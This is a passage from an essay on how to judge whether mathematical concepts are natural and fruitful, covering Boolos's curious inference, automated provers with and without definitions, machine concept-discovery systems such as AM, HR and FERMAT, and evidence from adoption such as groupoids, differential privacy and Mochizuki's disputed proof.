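Tappenden argues that the mathematical reasons for preferring the Legendre symbol are as substantial as the reasons for preferring one classification to another in physics or biology. This is his answer to someone who accepts every theorem about the symbol but says that calling it natural only reports what people find convenient. He concedes that it won't persuade a person who thinks all such distinctions, in every science, are matters of convenience.

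Corfield describes how mathematicians disagree about groupoids. A group is a system, often of symmetries, in which any two members combine, and a groupoid is a more general system in which only some pairs need to combine. One side treats "groupoid" as an artificial category like "cubeprime". Another compares it to "bush", a useful word that doesn't mark a natural kind. Supporters think it does mark a natural kind, like "copper". They point out that mathematicians discovered groupoids independently many times, and that groupoids help in studying crystals and the energy levels of atoms. All three sides agree that some concepts are artificial, and disagree only about which. Corfield leaves open whether a concept's value to mathematics depends on how human minds work or have been trained to work.

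Some evidence suggests that human interests play a part. Corfield quotes the mathematician Ronald Solomon's observation that most finite groups belong to one large family. But the groups that turn up in number theory, topology, chemistry and physics tend to be close to the simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, or to groups that arise in studying them. Corfield asks what interests determine how mathematicians divide their attention among groups, and a different investigator might divide it differently. In *Naturalness in Mathematics*, San Mauro and Venturi (2015) found that mathematicians have used the word "natural" far more in recent decades. They argue that what counts as natural changes over time and that the word is partly a recommendation.

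Theorems don't depend on people's interests. For example, the Legendre symbol is the only non-trivial homomorphism of its kind, regardless of what mathematicians find interesting. People's interests do affect which theorems they consider important and which generalisations they think are worth pursuing. So judging that a concept's unexpected properties are important depends more on human psychology than showing that it has them.

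The answer affects how to treat a concept that suits a machine better than people. If naturalness belongs to the subject, a machine's concept could be natural even if every human finds it ugly. Friedman similarly held that the basic facts in an explanation can be as strange as you like, as long as there are fewer independent facts overall. If naturalness does belong to the subject, people should ask the machine for theorems about the concept and give little weight to their own discomfort. They should also expect investigators with different minds to arrive at some of the same concepts, as mathematicians did with groupoids.

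If naturalness depends on psychology, people and machines may need different concepts. A system that can easily handle a million cases gains little from a symbol that reduces eight cases to two. Its most useful concepts might group cases in ways that no person could follow. Its success with them wouldn't show that our concepts were mistaken. People could still insist on concepts they can use themselves, but neither our dislike of the system's concepts nor our inability to use them would show that they were incorrect or unfruitful.

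Equivalent definitions can sometimes satisfy both sides. The Legendre symbol has a three-clause definition, which a beginner can apply by squaring numbers, and another that describes it as a homomorphism. A machine could likewise use one version of a concept and give people another, along with a proof that the two are equivalent. The dispute matters most for concepts that have no version short enough for a person to use.

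## Measuring what new theorems the concept makes possible

A proper definition can't let us prove anything new about familiar objects, because we can always replace the defined term with its defining condition. Yet mathematicians credit concepts such as Dedekind's integers with making theorems possible.

This is because people and computers have limited time. Suppose 31 definitions form a chain in which each one after the first mentions the previous one twice. Writing out the last definition in the original vocabulary by substitution takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the first. Substitution doesn't always give the shortest formula, though. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) uses a theorem that definitions repeating one fixed pattern have an equivalent formula in the original vocabulary whose length grows only polynomially with the number of repetitions.

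A concept can also make a proof easier to find, by suggesting lemmas that nobody would think of in the old vocabulary, and it can raise new questions. Tappenden cites André Weil's observation that Gauss couldn't even conjecture the right law for fourth powers until he had extended the whole numbers.

### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos showed how large the gain can be in a 1987 article, "A Curious Inference". It has five premises about a function f and a set D:

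- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- 1 is in D
- if x is in D, then x + 1 is in D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) is in D. The obvious proof starts with 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). But f grows extremely fast. By the first three premises, f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y 2s, each the exponent of the one below. f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s. *Some more curious inferences* describes f(4, 4) as larger than any integer that might naturally appear in science, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

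A short proof needs some definitions. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every inductive set. Finally, call row x good if the set of all y for which f(x, y) is reachable is inductive. The proof then has three steps:

1. Row 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and each later value is two more than the one before.
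2. If row x is good, so is row x + 1. Its first value is 2. If f(x + 1, y) is reachable, it belongs to every inductive set, including the set of all z for which f(x, z) is reachable. So f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is reachable, and by the third premise this is f(x + 1, y + 1).
3. Applying step 2 four times shows that row 5 is good. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable too. D is an inductive set, so it contains f(5, 5).

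Ketland estimates that the full formal version of Boolos's short proof takes a few pages. *Boolos Curious Inference* divides the proof into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked each one quickly.

Most of the difference in length between the two proofs comes from the short proof's use of second-order logic, and the definitions account for the rest. The definition of "reachable" refers to every inductive set. Second-order logic allows statements about all sets, but the first-order logic of the obvious proof doesn't. The short proof also relies on the comprehension principle, which states that for any condition expressible in the logic, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. If we kept second-order logic but wrote out "inductive" and "reachable" in full each time, the proof would be longer, but not astronomically so.

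*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that Boolos's figure for the long proof, on the order of f(5, 5) steps, applies to "cut-free" systems. A cut is a step that uses a separately proved lemma, so a cut-free proof has no lemmas. Allowing lemmas would shorten the first-order proof, but its length would still be astronomical. Removing the lemmas from a proof of n symbols lengthens it to at most roughly a tower of n 2s, and n would have to be astronomical for that tower to reach f(5, 5).

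Anyone who measures how much a concept shortens proofs should use the same logic and axioms with and without it. Otherwise a proposer could add a powerful axiom along with a harmless definition and credit the definition with the shorter proofs.

### Giving the definitions to automatic provers

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to automatic provers that work in higher-order logic, which can also quantify over sets. The provers failed with the stronger logic alone. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one for the statement that f(x, y) is reachable. With these, three provers succeeded within the limit of 300 seconds of computing time, and they found the necessary lemmas themselves.

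| Definitions supplied | E | Zipperposition | Leo-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | failed | failed | failed |
| Two | 13.8 s | 85.7 s | 231.0 s |
| Two, written as claims that such sets exist | failed | failed | 215.8 s |
| One, combining the two | 0.3 s | failed | failed |

The last three rows use the same concepts, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the concepts, and also on the time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, only E would have succeeded, and someone who tested only Zipperposition would have found no benefit.

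The experiment is good evidence that finding a definition can be the hard part of finding a proof. But it is a weak test of the definitions, because it used a single problem and the definitions came from a known solution to that problem. Someone proposing a concept can nearly always find one problem that suits it.

### Which consequences matter

Counting the theorems a concept makes possible is useless because trivial ones are so easy to produce. For example, we can define a concept that covers the whole numbers whose digits add up to 17, then prove that 89 is one, that 98 is one, and so on forever. We can even prove a general theorem, that none of them is divisible by 3, since a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. A machine could add a thousand such results to a formal library overnight.

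Tappenden's test, whether a result helps answer an existing "why?" question, excludes nearly all of these. He uses explanation as a benchmark because philosophers understand it better than other sources of significance. An overseer can make the test stricter by asking for evidence that people had the question before they saw the concept. Quadratic reciprocity passes, since Gauss was already asking for more natural proofs of it two centuries ago.

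In his later work on science, Lakatos held that a change to a theory counts as progress only if it predicts novel facts and some of those predictions turn out to be right. By the same standard, a concept should get credit only for results that its proposer didn't design it to produce. Corfield's "cubeprime" numbers fail this test because he designed them to make a particular law true.

Both standards need a judge who knows the subject well enough to decide whether an answer explains anything, and whether a result is novel or the proposer just left it out of the description.

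### The with-and-without test

A with-and-without test relies less on such judgement. It compares what the same solver achieves with and without the concept. The solver can be a person, but using an automatic prover allows the tester to repeat the comparison many times and erase the concept completely between runs.

Before seeing the concept, someone other than its proposer chooses a set of problems and states them in the existing vocabulary. The prover then attempts each problem twice, once with the concept in its library and once without, using the same computing budget each time. The tester compares how many problems the prover solved each way and how long the proofs are.

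Stating the problems in the existing vocabulary matters because a new definition can make problems stated in its own terms easy. Under the engineer's definition, a prover could quickly show that thousands of programs are "safe", including the one that deletes the customer database. But the definition wouldn't help the prover determine whether a program leaves every customer record intact.

The tester should report the problems gained and lost separately, because the same net gain can be stronger or weaker evidence that the concept helps. Suppose the prover solves 40 of 100 problems without the concept and 46 with it. It may have gained six problems and lost none. If the concept made no difference, and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the probability that all six would be gains is 1/64, or about 0.016. But the prover may instead have gained ten problems and lost four.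 Under the same assumption, the probability of a split at least that favourable is about 0.09.

A fair comparison of proof lengths uses only problems solved both with and without the concept, and it counts the concept's definition and lemmas once. Suppose the prover solves 40 problems without the concept, with proofs averaging 100 lines. With the concept, it solves the same 40 in an average of 80 lines, plus 10 harder ones in an average of 300. The overall average rises to 124 lines because of the harder problems, even though the average for the original 40 fell.

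Other choices can decide the result:

- **Lemmas.** A concept usually arrives with lemmas about it, and these may be doing the work. The tester can add a third run with the lemmas restated in the old vocabulary, to separate their value from that of the concept.
- **Prior knowledge.** A language model may have read about the concept in training, in which case the run "without" it isn't really without it.
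- **Proof system.** According to *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, the standard systems that allow lemmas agree on proof length up to a polynomial, while cut-free systems can differ from them by much more.

### How the budget can reverse the result

The choice of budget has already reversed one published result. LEGO-Prover, a system from 2024, builds a library of lemmas as it works and is supposed to reuse them on later problems. The theory behind it resembles the case for new concepts, although it stores lemmas and not definitions. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, compared it with a simpler method that prompts the same language model repeatedly, without a library. They used miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

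| Language model | No library | Library, same number of attempts | Library, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The library seems to help the two stronger models when both methods get the same number of attempts. But using the library made each attempt cost about 6 times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The advantage disappeared when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the two methods on the same budget.

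They also checked whether the prover used its library. Across all their runs, no lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the records released with the original system, which had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. The prover had reused only one of them word for word, and only once. So even if the library had improved the scores, lemma reuse couldn't have been the reason.

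These models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of a library. But there is recent evidence of a similar problem. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with versions that had no intermediate claims. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the claims added more to the proof's size than they saved, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

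Aryal also estimated how much each proof could be shortened by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction and Mathlib's 73%. Part of this difference came from automatic tactics, commands that generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs that used none, the figures were 55% and 86%. Comparisons of proof length should therefore also keep the use of automation the same.

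The caution about intermediate claims also applies to definitions. Most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions in the benchmark by Arnal and colleagues introduced new definitions, but that doesn't show that the definitions helped. To find out, someone would have to remove them and run the prover again.

### AM and HR

Nobody seems to have run a full with-and-without test on machine-proposed concepts. Researchers have mostly judged them by whether they looked interesting or matched concepts people already valued.

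The best-known early program is AM, which Douglas Lenat described in 1977. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts, most of them about sets. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AM used 243 heuristics for forming new concepts and deciding which to pursue. AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

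In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that the published description of AM didn't match how the program actually worked, so readers couldn't tell how much of a discovery came from general rules and how much from rules written with that discovery in mind. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown proposed that AM succeeded because it stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to such a program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. If they were right, much of AM's success came from the choice of language.

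Simon Colton's program HR, from around 2000, built concepts from earlier ones using a few general rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe how it scored each concept by simple measures, such as how few steps it took to build and how many later concepts used it. One of its inventions was the refactorable number, a number divisible by its number of divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6.

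| Number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of divisors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Refactorable | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

To build the concept, a program only has to start with "a divides b", count the divisors of b, and check whether that count divides b.

The refactorable numbers have properties that their definition doesn't state. For example, every odd one is a perfect square. The divisors of a number n come in pairs, d and n/d, except when the two are equal, so n has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a square. If n is odd, all its divisors are odd. If it is also refactorable, its number of divisors is one of those divisors, so that number is odd and n is a square.

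It follows that a refactorable number always leaves remainder 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. An odd refactorable number is a square, so it leaves remainder 1. If a refactorable number is twice an odd number m, it has twice as many divisors as m, so m is also refactorable. That makes m an odd square, so 2m leaves remainder 2. All other even numbers are multiples of 4, which leave remainder 0 or 4. There are also infinitely many refactorable numbers, because for every prime p, the number p^(p − 1) has exactly p divisors and is divisible by p.

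This is more than "cubeprime" could yield, but these facts don't answer any question people had before the concept was introduced, and the proofs are short applications of what number theorists already knew about divisors. Judging by the known results, the concept is correct and mildly interesting, but there is little sign that it is fruitful.

Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already studied the same numbers in 1990, under the name "tau numbers". They had proved that the proportion of whole numbers that are tau numbers approaches zero as the range grows. HR reached the same concept independently, but this is only weak evidence that the concept is natural, because counting divisors and testing divisibility are among the first things anyone does in number theory, and there are few short ways to combine them.

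### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

HR's designers chose its measures of interest by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a computer learn such measures. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program forms definitions and conjectures and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. The program earns a point each time it reaches an item on a fixed list. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the list for one finite field, a number system with 27 members, has 67 items.

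Their method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write many small programs that score how interesting a concept is. It keeps the best and asks the model to improve them. From time to time, the model also extracts useful pieces of code and saves them for reuse. FunSearch, an earlier method, served as the comparison. In this experiment it was EvoAbstract without the step that saves code. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run:

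| Way of judging interest | Starting from zero and "add 1" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's best measure (few steps to build) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

When starting from basic arithmetic, both evolved methods did much better than the others and reached concepts such as powers and primes. Starting only from zero and "add 1", they reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. But even 24 items are only 13% of the list, and the programs found few of the conjectures on it. By the time they found primes, they had usually collected so many other concepts that they made little use of primes.

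The comparison unfairly favours the evolved methods over HR's measures, because only the evolved methods were selected by their scores on the list used for the comparison. A fairer design would select methods on half of the list and score them on the other half, ideally drawn from a different branch of mathematics.

The last two rows in effect compare the search with and without EvoAbstract's own concepts, the pieces of code it saved. Scores were higher with them only when the search started from basic arithmetic. That difference of 1.57 items is no evidence of a real gain, because EvoAbstract's scores varied between its four runs with a standard deviation of 10.5. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that on the other two starts the saved code sped up early progress but then made it harder for the model to produce anything different, so a new concept can hold back a solver that relies on it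 too much.

### Recovering the Euler characteristic

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, set a harder task, based on the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra. Mathematicians eventually explained why the total V − E + F varies from shape to shape by using three quantities called Betti numbers. For a closed surface, b₀ is the number of separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes if the surface has two sides, and b₂ is 1 for a connected surface of that kind. The totals then agree:

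V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

A sphere gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and a ring gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The system had to discover such a connection from data on surfaces divided into triangles. Each surface came as two tables, one recording which corners belong to which edges and the other recording which edges belong to which triangles.

The system's conjecturing agent proposes statements that fit the data. Its sceptical agent changes how much weight each surface gets, which can reveal counterexamples. A prover then checks each statement. The conjecturing agent earns most of its reward for statements the prover can establish and a little for longer statements, but none for mentioning V − E + F or a Betti number.

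Aggarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On spheres and rings, only the full system produced a proven statement that connected the two ideas.

| System | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using b₁ | Proven statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| No reward for provability | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
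| Conjecturing alone, without learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward for provability clearly changed how often b₁ appeared, but barely changed how often V − E + F did. This fits the history. Euler noticed V − E + F by looking at examples, while the Betti numbers came from later attempts to explain and prove the formula.

The main weakness is how much the researchers supplied. The system received each table's dimensions, rank and nullity, which are standard quantities from linear algebra. With these, b₁ is the nullity of the first table minus the rank of the second, and b₂ is the nullity of the second. The historical breakthrough was seeing that tables like these describe the shape of a surface at all. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to control for, but reply that conjecturing alone, given the same quantities, found nothing in 750 statements, so the right combination wasn't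 obvious. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the system repeated the historical discovery, only that the task was hard for that search method.

### The value of rediscovery

Rediscovery experiments are useful because people already know the answer. If a system reaches primes or Betti numbers without help, its methods can produce at least some useful concepts, and removing parts of the system can show which methods matter. A system that never recovers anything people value would give little reason to trust its new proposals.

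A benchmark of known concepts, like the one in FERMAT, gives no points for a new concept, even one better than anything in the textbook. It may even train a system to imitate human taste. If a machine's most useful concepts differ from ours, a high score could mean the machine is missing them.

Researchers also know which concept they hope to find when they choose the data, the starting quantities and the rules for combining them. In a new subject, nobody would know which choices make it possible to find a good concept. If a language model is involved, it may reproduce the concept from its training data rather than discover it.

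Finally, recovering a good concept doesn't mean recognising it. The full system in the polyhedra experiment produced 410 statements during evaluation, of which about 23 mentioned b₁. The researchers could pick these out because they knew what to look for. Someone reading 410 statements about an unfamiliar subject would have to test the concepts in them one by one. The reward for provability wouldn't be enough to identify the good ones, since most of the statements the prover accepted used neither of the two ideas.

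## Reading the evidence of adoption over time

A slower way to judge a concept is to see who keeps using it. People who adopt a concept try it on their own problems, many of which its proposer never thought of. Learning a concept also takes effort, so people who gain nothing from it tend to drop it. If number theorists, physicists and engineers all keep using the same concept, they have tested it more widely than its proposer could.

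But people also adopt concepts because a famous researcher uses them, because they are in fashion, because a course included them or because the software already has them. Influences like these push many people in the same direction, so a large number of adopters may show little. Suppose n people each estimate how useful a concept is, their errors are equally large, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is only as reliable as the average of

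n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 people are worth about 10 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 2. Adding more people barely helps, because for a positive ρ the result never exceeds 1/ρ. Differences between the adopters matter more than their number.

### Theorems, definitions and later use

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) measures how well later use matches what mathematicians consider important. Many files in Mathlib begin with a note listing their main results and definitions. Gangloff used these lists as labels of importance, which cover 3,205 of about 237,000 theorems and 2,735 of 43,306 definitions.

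Gangloff then tried to predict the labels in three ways. The first used features available as soon as an entry exists, such as the length of a theorem's statement, the size of its proof, and how far it differs from earlier entries. The second used the number of other entries that later relied on the entry and the branches of mathematics they came from. The third asked a language model to rate how significant mathematicians would find the entry. Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a labelled entry above an unlabelled one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

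| Entries | Features at the outset | Later use | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 0.783 | 0.581 | 0.759 |
| Definitions | 0.609 | 0.677 | 0.549 |

For theorems, adding later use to the initial features didn't improve the score. Adding it also made almost no difference when Gangloff instead used labels based on whether theorems have names or appear on lists such as "100 theorems". Much of what makes mathematicians single out a theorem is already visible in its statement and proof. For definitions, later use was the best of the three predictors. A formula fitted to theorems, using both initial features and later use, scored only 0.522 on definitions.

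Gangloff also tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 would be among the most used in a 2026 version. Once the prediction accounted for how much people used each definition in 2024, the definition's form did not improve it. Form also did not clearly help to predict which definitions would grow most in use.

Gangloff used the curated lists as they stood at four past dates to predict which theorems people would add later, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85. Predicting which results later papers would cite was harder. The best simple predictor scored 0.625, and it used whether the authors stated the result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma.

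Gangloff describes several ways attention can mislead. Famous authors attract citations, whoever proves a result first tends to get their name on it, and teachers choose results that are easy to present. A dull lemma can collect many citations because other proofs depend on it. These distortions affect different labels, so a pattern that appears under all the labels is less likely to come from any one distortion. When tested on another library, Metamath, weights fitted to Mathlib picked out theorems on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But this agreement may partly reflect shared training, since the people who built the two libraries learned much the same mathematics.

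The study is a single-author preprint. It used language models from 2024, and newer ones might judge definitions better. The labels come from Mathlib's own contributors, who listed the main definitions. A contributor probably already has plans for a definition they list, so the match with later use may partly reflect those plans being carried out. Knowing such plans, a person might also foresee a use that Gangloff's features can't detect. Every definition in the study had already passed Mathlib's review, so the results concern which accepted definitions matter most and offer little help in recognising a bad one.

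### Differential privacy, from 2006 to the US census

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a condition on any procedure M that publishes statistics from a database and adds some random noise. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, it requires

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

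If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals little about that person.

Differential privacy had an advantage over earlier definitions when data about the same people were published more than once. Suppose one hospital's data show that a patient has either flu or cancer, and another's show that the same patient has either cancer or asthma. Each release alone hides the diagnosis, but together they show that it is cancer. If two releases satisfy differential privacy with privacy-loss limits ε₁ and ε₂, their combined privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

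The US Census Bureau used a variant of differential privacy for a map of commuting in 2008. Google adopted the idea for browser statistics in 2014, and Apple adopted it for data from its devices in 2016. The Bureau chose it for the 2020 census after an experiment in which its staff reconstructed individual records from the tables published for 2010. It released the first detailed results in August 2021, fifteen years after the definition appeared. Adoption for such different purposes is good evidence that the concept is fruitful, although fame and imitation probably also helped it spread.

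But the census used a relaxed version of the condition, with a total ε of 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts. The factor e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy. That is the worst case, and the noise may protect people much better in practice. Some demographers objected that the noise made figures for small areas unreliable. Anyone who counts the census as an adoption of differential privacy should therefore check which version the Bureau adopted and how strong its guarantee was.

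### Grassmann and delayed recognition

Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a general theory of space in 1844. It included much of what students now learn as linear algebra and a way of multiplying directed lengths to get areas. In the plane, the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, so (2, 1) and (1, 3) give 6 − 1 = 5, the area of the parallelogram they span. Reversing the order changes the sign, and the same idea works in any number of dimensions.

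Someone who judged Hermann Grassmann's theory by its adoption twenty years after he published it in 1844 would have called it a failure. Few people read his book, the *Ausdehnungslehre*. August Möbius declined to review it, and in 1847 Ernst Kummer reported to the Prussian authorities that Grassmann's work contained good material in a poor form. Grassmann rewrote the book in 1862 with little more success, and around 1864 his publisher pulped some 600 unsold copies of the original. Hermann Hankel drew attention to the theory in 1867. In 1888, eleven years after Grassmann's death, Giuseppe Peano used it to give an early version of the modern definition of a vector space.

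Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini (2015) looked for similar delays in the citation records of about 22 million scientific papers, covering more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to those in its best year, then scored how far the actual citations fell below the line. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily scores 0, while one with no citations for 20 years and then 20 in the next year scores 190. The scores showed no clear boundary between delayed papers and ordinary ones. Many papers with long delays were revived by researchers in another field.

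The method can't identify a good idea that nobody has revived yet. It also measures neglect of a paper, which is not always neglect of its concept. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what are now called principal components scored highly because its citations rose sharply around 2000. But statisticians had used principal components for decades by then, after Harold Hotelling reintroduced them in 1933.

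### The long argument over groupoids

*The importance of mathematical conceptualisation*, a chapter of Corfield's 2003 book, describes how slowly groupoids spread. The mathematician Ronald Brown explains them using car journeys. Round trips from Bangor, in Wales, form a group, because any trip can follow any other. Journeys between cities form a groupoid, because a journey from London can follow only one that ends in London.

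Heinrich Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926. Critics objected that groups already suffice. If we fix a route from Bangor to every city, we can turn a journey from London to Birmingham into a round trip from Bangor by driving to London first and from Birmingham back to Bangor afterwards. The groupoid then seems to add only a list of cities. Brown and Alan Weinstein replied that the structure of a finite-dimensional vector space is likewise determined by its dimension, yet nobody thinks vector spaces are trivial, because the maps between them are what matter. The fixed routes are also arbitrary, and choosing them can hide a problem's symmetry.

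Groupoids have a clear advantage in a basic problem about loops. A standard theorem lets us calculate the loops in a space from the loops in two overlapping pieces, but only if the overlap is connected. If we cover a circle with two arcs, they overlap in two separate places, so the theorem doesn't apply. The groupoid version allows a base point in each place. Each arc then gives a path between the two points, and going out along one arc and back along the other gives a loop around the circle. Repeated loops don't cancel, so they correspond to the integers.

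Mathematicians already had other proofs of that result. Corfield suggests that groupoids spread slowly because they reorganised existing mathematics and opened new areas, but solved no famous old problem. Opinions of groupoids differed for decades. In the 1977 edition of their topology textbook, Richard Crowell and Ralph Fox called the help groupoids gave "an interesting curiosity". Alexander Grothendieck called their systematic use a significant advance in 1985, but in 1994 Alain Connes wrote that it was fashionable to despise them. Two years later, Weinstein still had to argue for them in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

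People kept inventing groupoids independently, which fashion can't easily explain. George Mackey needed essentially the same concept in ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods, and called it a "virtual group". More than a dozen researchers separately devised a related concept, the Lie pseudoalgebra, and each gave it a different name. A new name suggests that the person who chose it wasn't following anyone. A search for papers that use the word "groupoid" would miss this evidence.

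### Inter-universal Teichmüller theory

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor greater than 1 and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, much less than 128. The conjecture says that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > d^(1 + ε).

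The proof depended on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which Mochizuki had built alone. That November, O'Neil (2012) wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument isn't a proof until it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 didn't lead to wider understanding, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by brief proofs stating that the result follows from the definitions. Spivak praised Stokes' theorem for much the same quality, so short proofs after long definitions don't show whether the definitions are good.

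During those years, the lack of adoption was weak evidence that the proof was wrong, because few people could follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki and then said that Corollary 3.12 of his third paper did not follow. IUT uses several copies of the same mathematical objects, kept apart by labels. Scholze and Stix argued that identifying the copies in the natural way leads to a contradiction, and that the labels don't repair the argument. Mochizuki replied that they had treated different objects as the same and simplified his theory until it no longer worked.

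James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, shares Scholze and Stix's concerns. In a comment on Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he compares the labels to putting the two sides of a faulty equation on separate computers so that neither computer reports an error. Mochizuki has rejected Boyd's account.

A journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki accepted the proof in 2020 and published it in 2021. The other editors said he took no part in the decision. Publication did little to change opinion. nLab's *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12*, a page on a wiki written by mathematicians, calls the corollary a conjecture and states that Scholze and Stix showed its proof to be incorrect. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) considers Mochizuki's proof incomplete and Scholze and Stix's argument wrong, and claims to have repaired the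 theory. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and the other experts Woit asked were pessimistic about Joshi's proof.

The question was still open in 2026. In March, ZEN Mathematics Center (2026) announced Project LANA, a collaboration between Japanese, Dutch and Canadian universities to check the theory in Lean. According to the project's July report, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, but the project hasn't decided whether this is a real gap or their own failure to understand. Mochizuki is also working on a formal version. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's post, points out that a Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle the main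 dispute, but that failing to produce one wouldn't prove that Mochizuki's argument can't work.

The supporters of Mochizuki's theory form a small group around him, so their number adds little evidence that it is correct. An objection to a specific step is much stronger evidence against the proof than the proof's unpopularity, because others can examine that step.

Some of Mochizuki's concepts might prove fruitful even if his proof of the abc conjecture fails. Boyd reports that some mathematicians are interested in the geometry in Mochizuki's papers and don't care about the conjecture. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027–28 to encourage collaboration on the wider subject. If people with no stake in the proof used these concepts to solve other problems, that would be better evidence for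 the concepts than more endorsements from Mochizuki's colleagues.

### First verdicts and later ones

Adoption takes years, so people often rely on experts' first impressions. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested how consistent these impressions are by having two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and more than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

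Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations reflect fashion. Even so, in this experiment, an early rejection was more informative about a paper's later influence than score differences among accepted papers.

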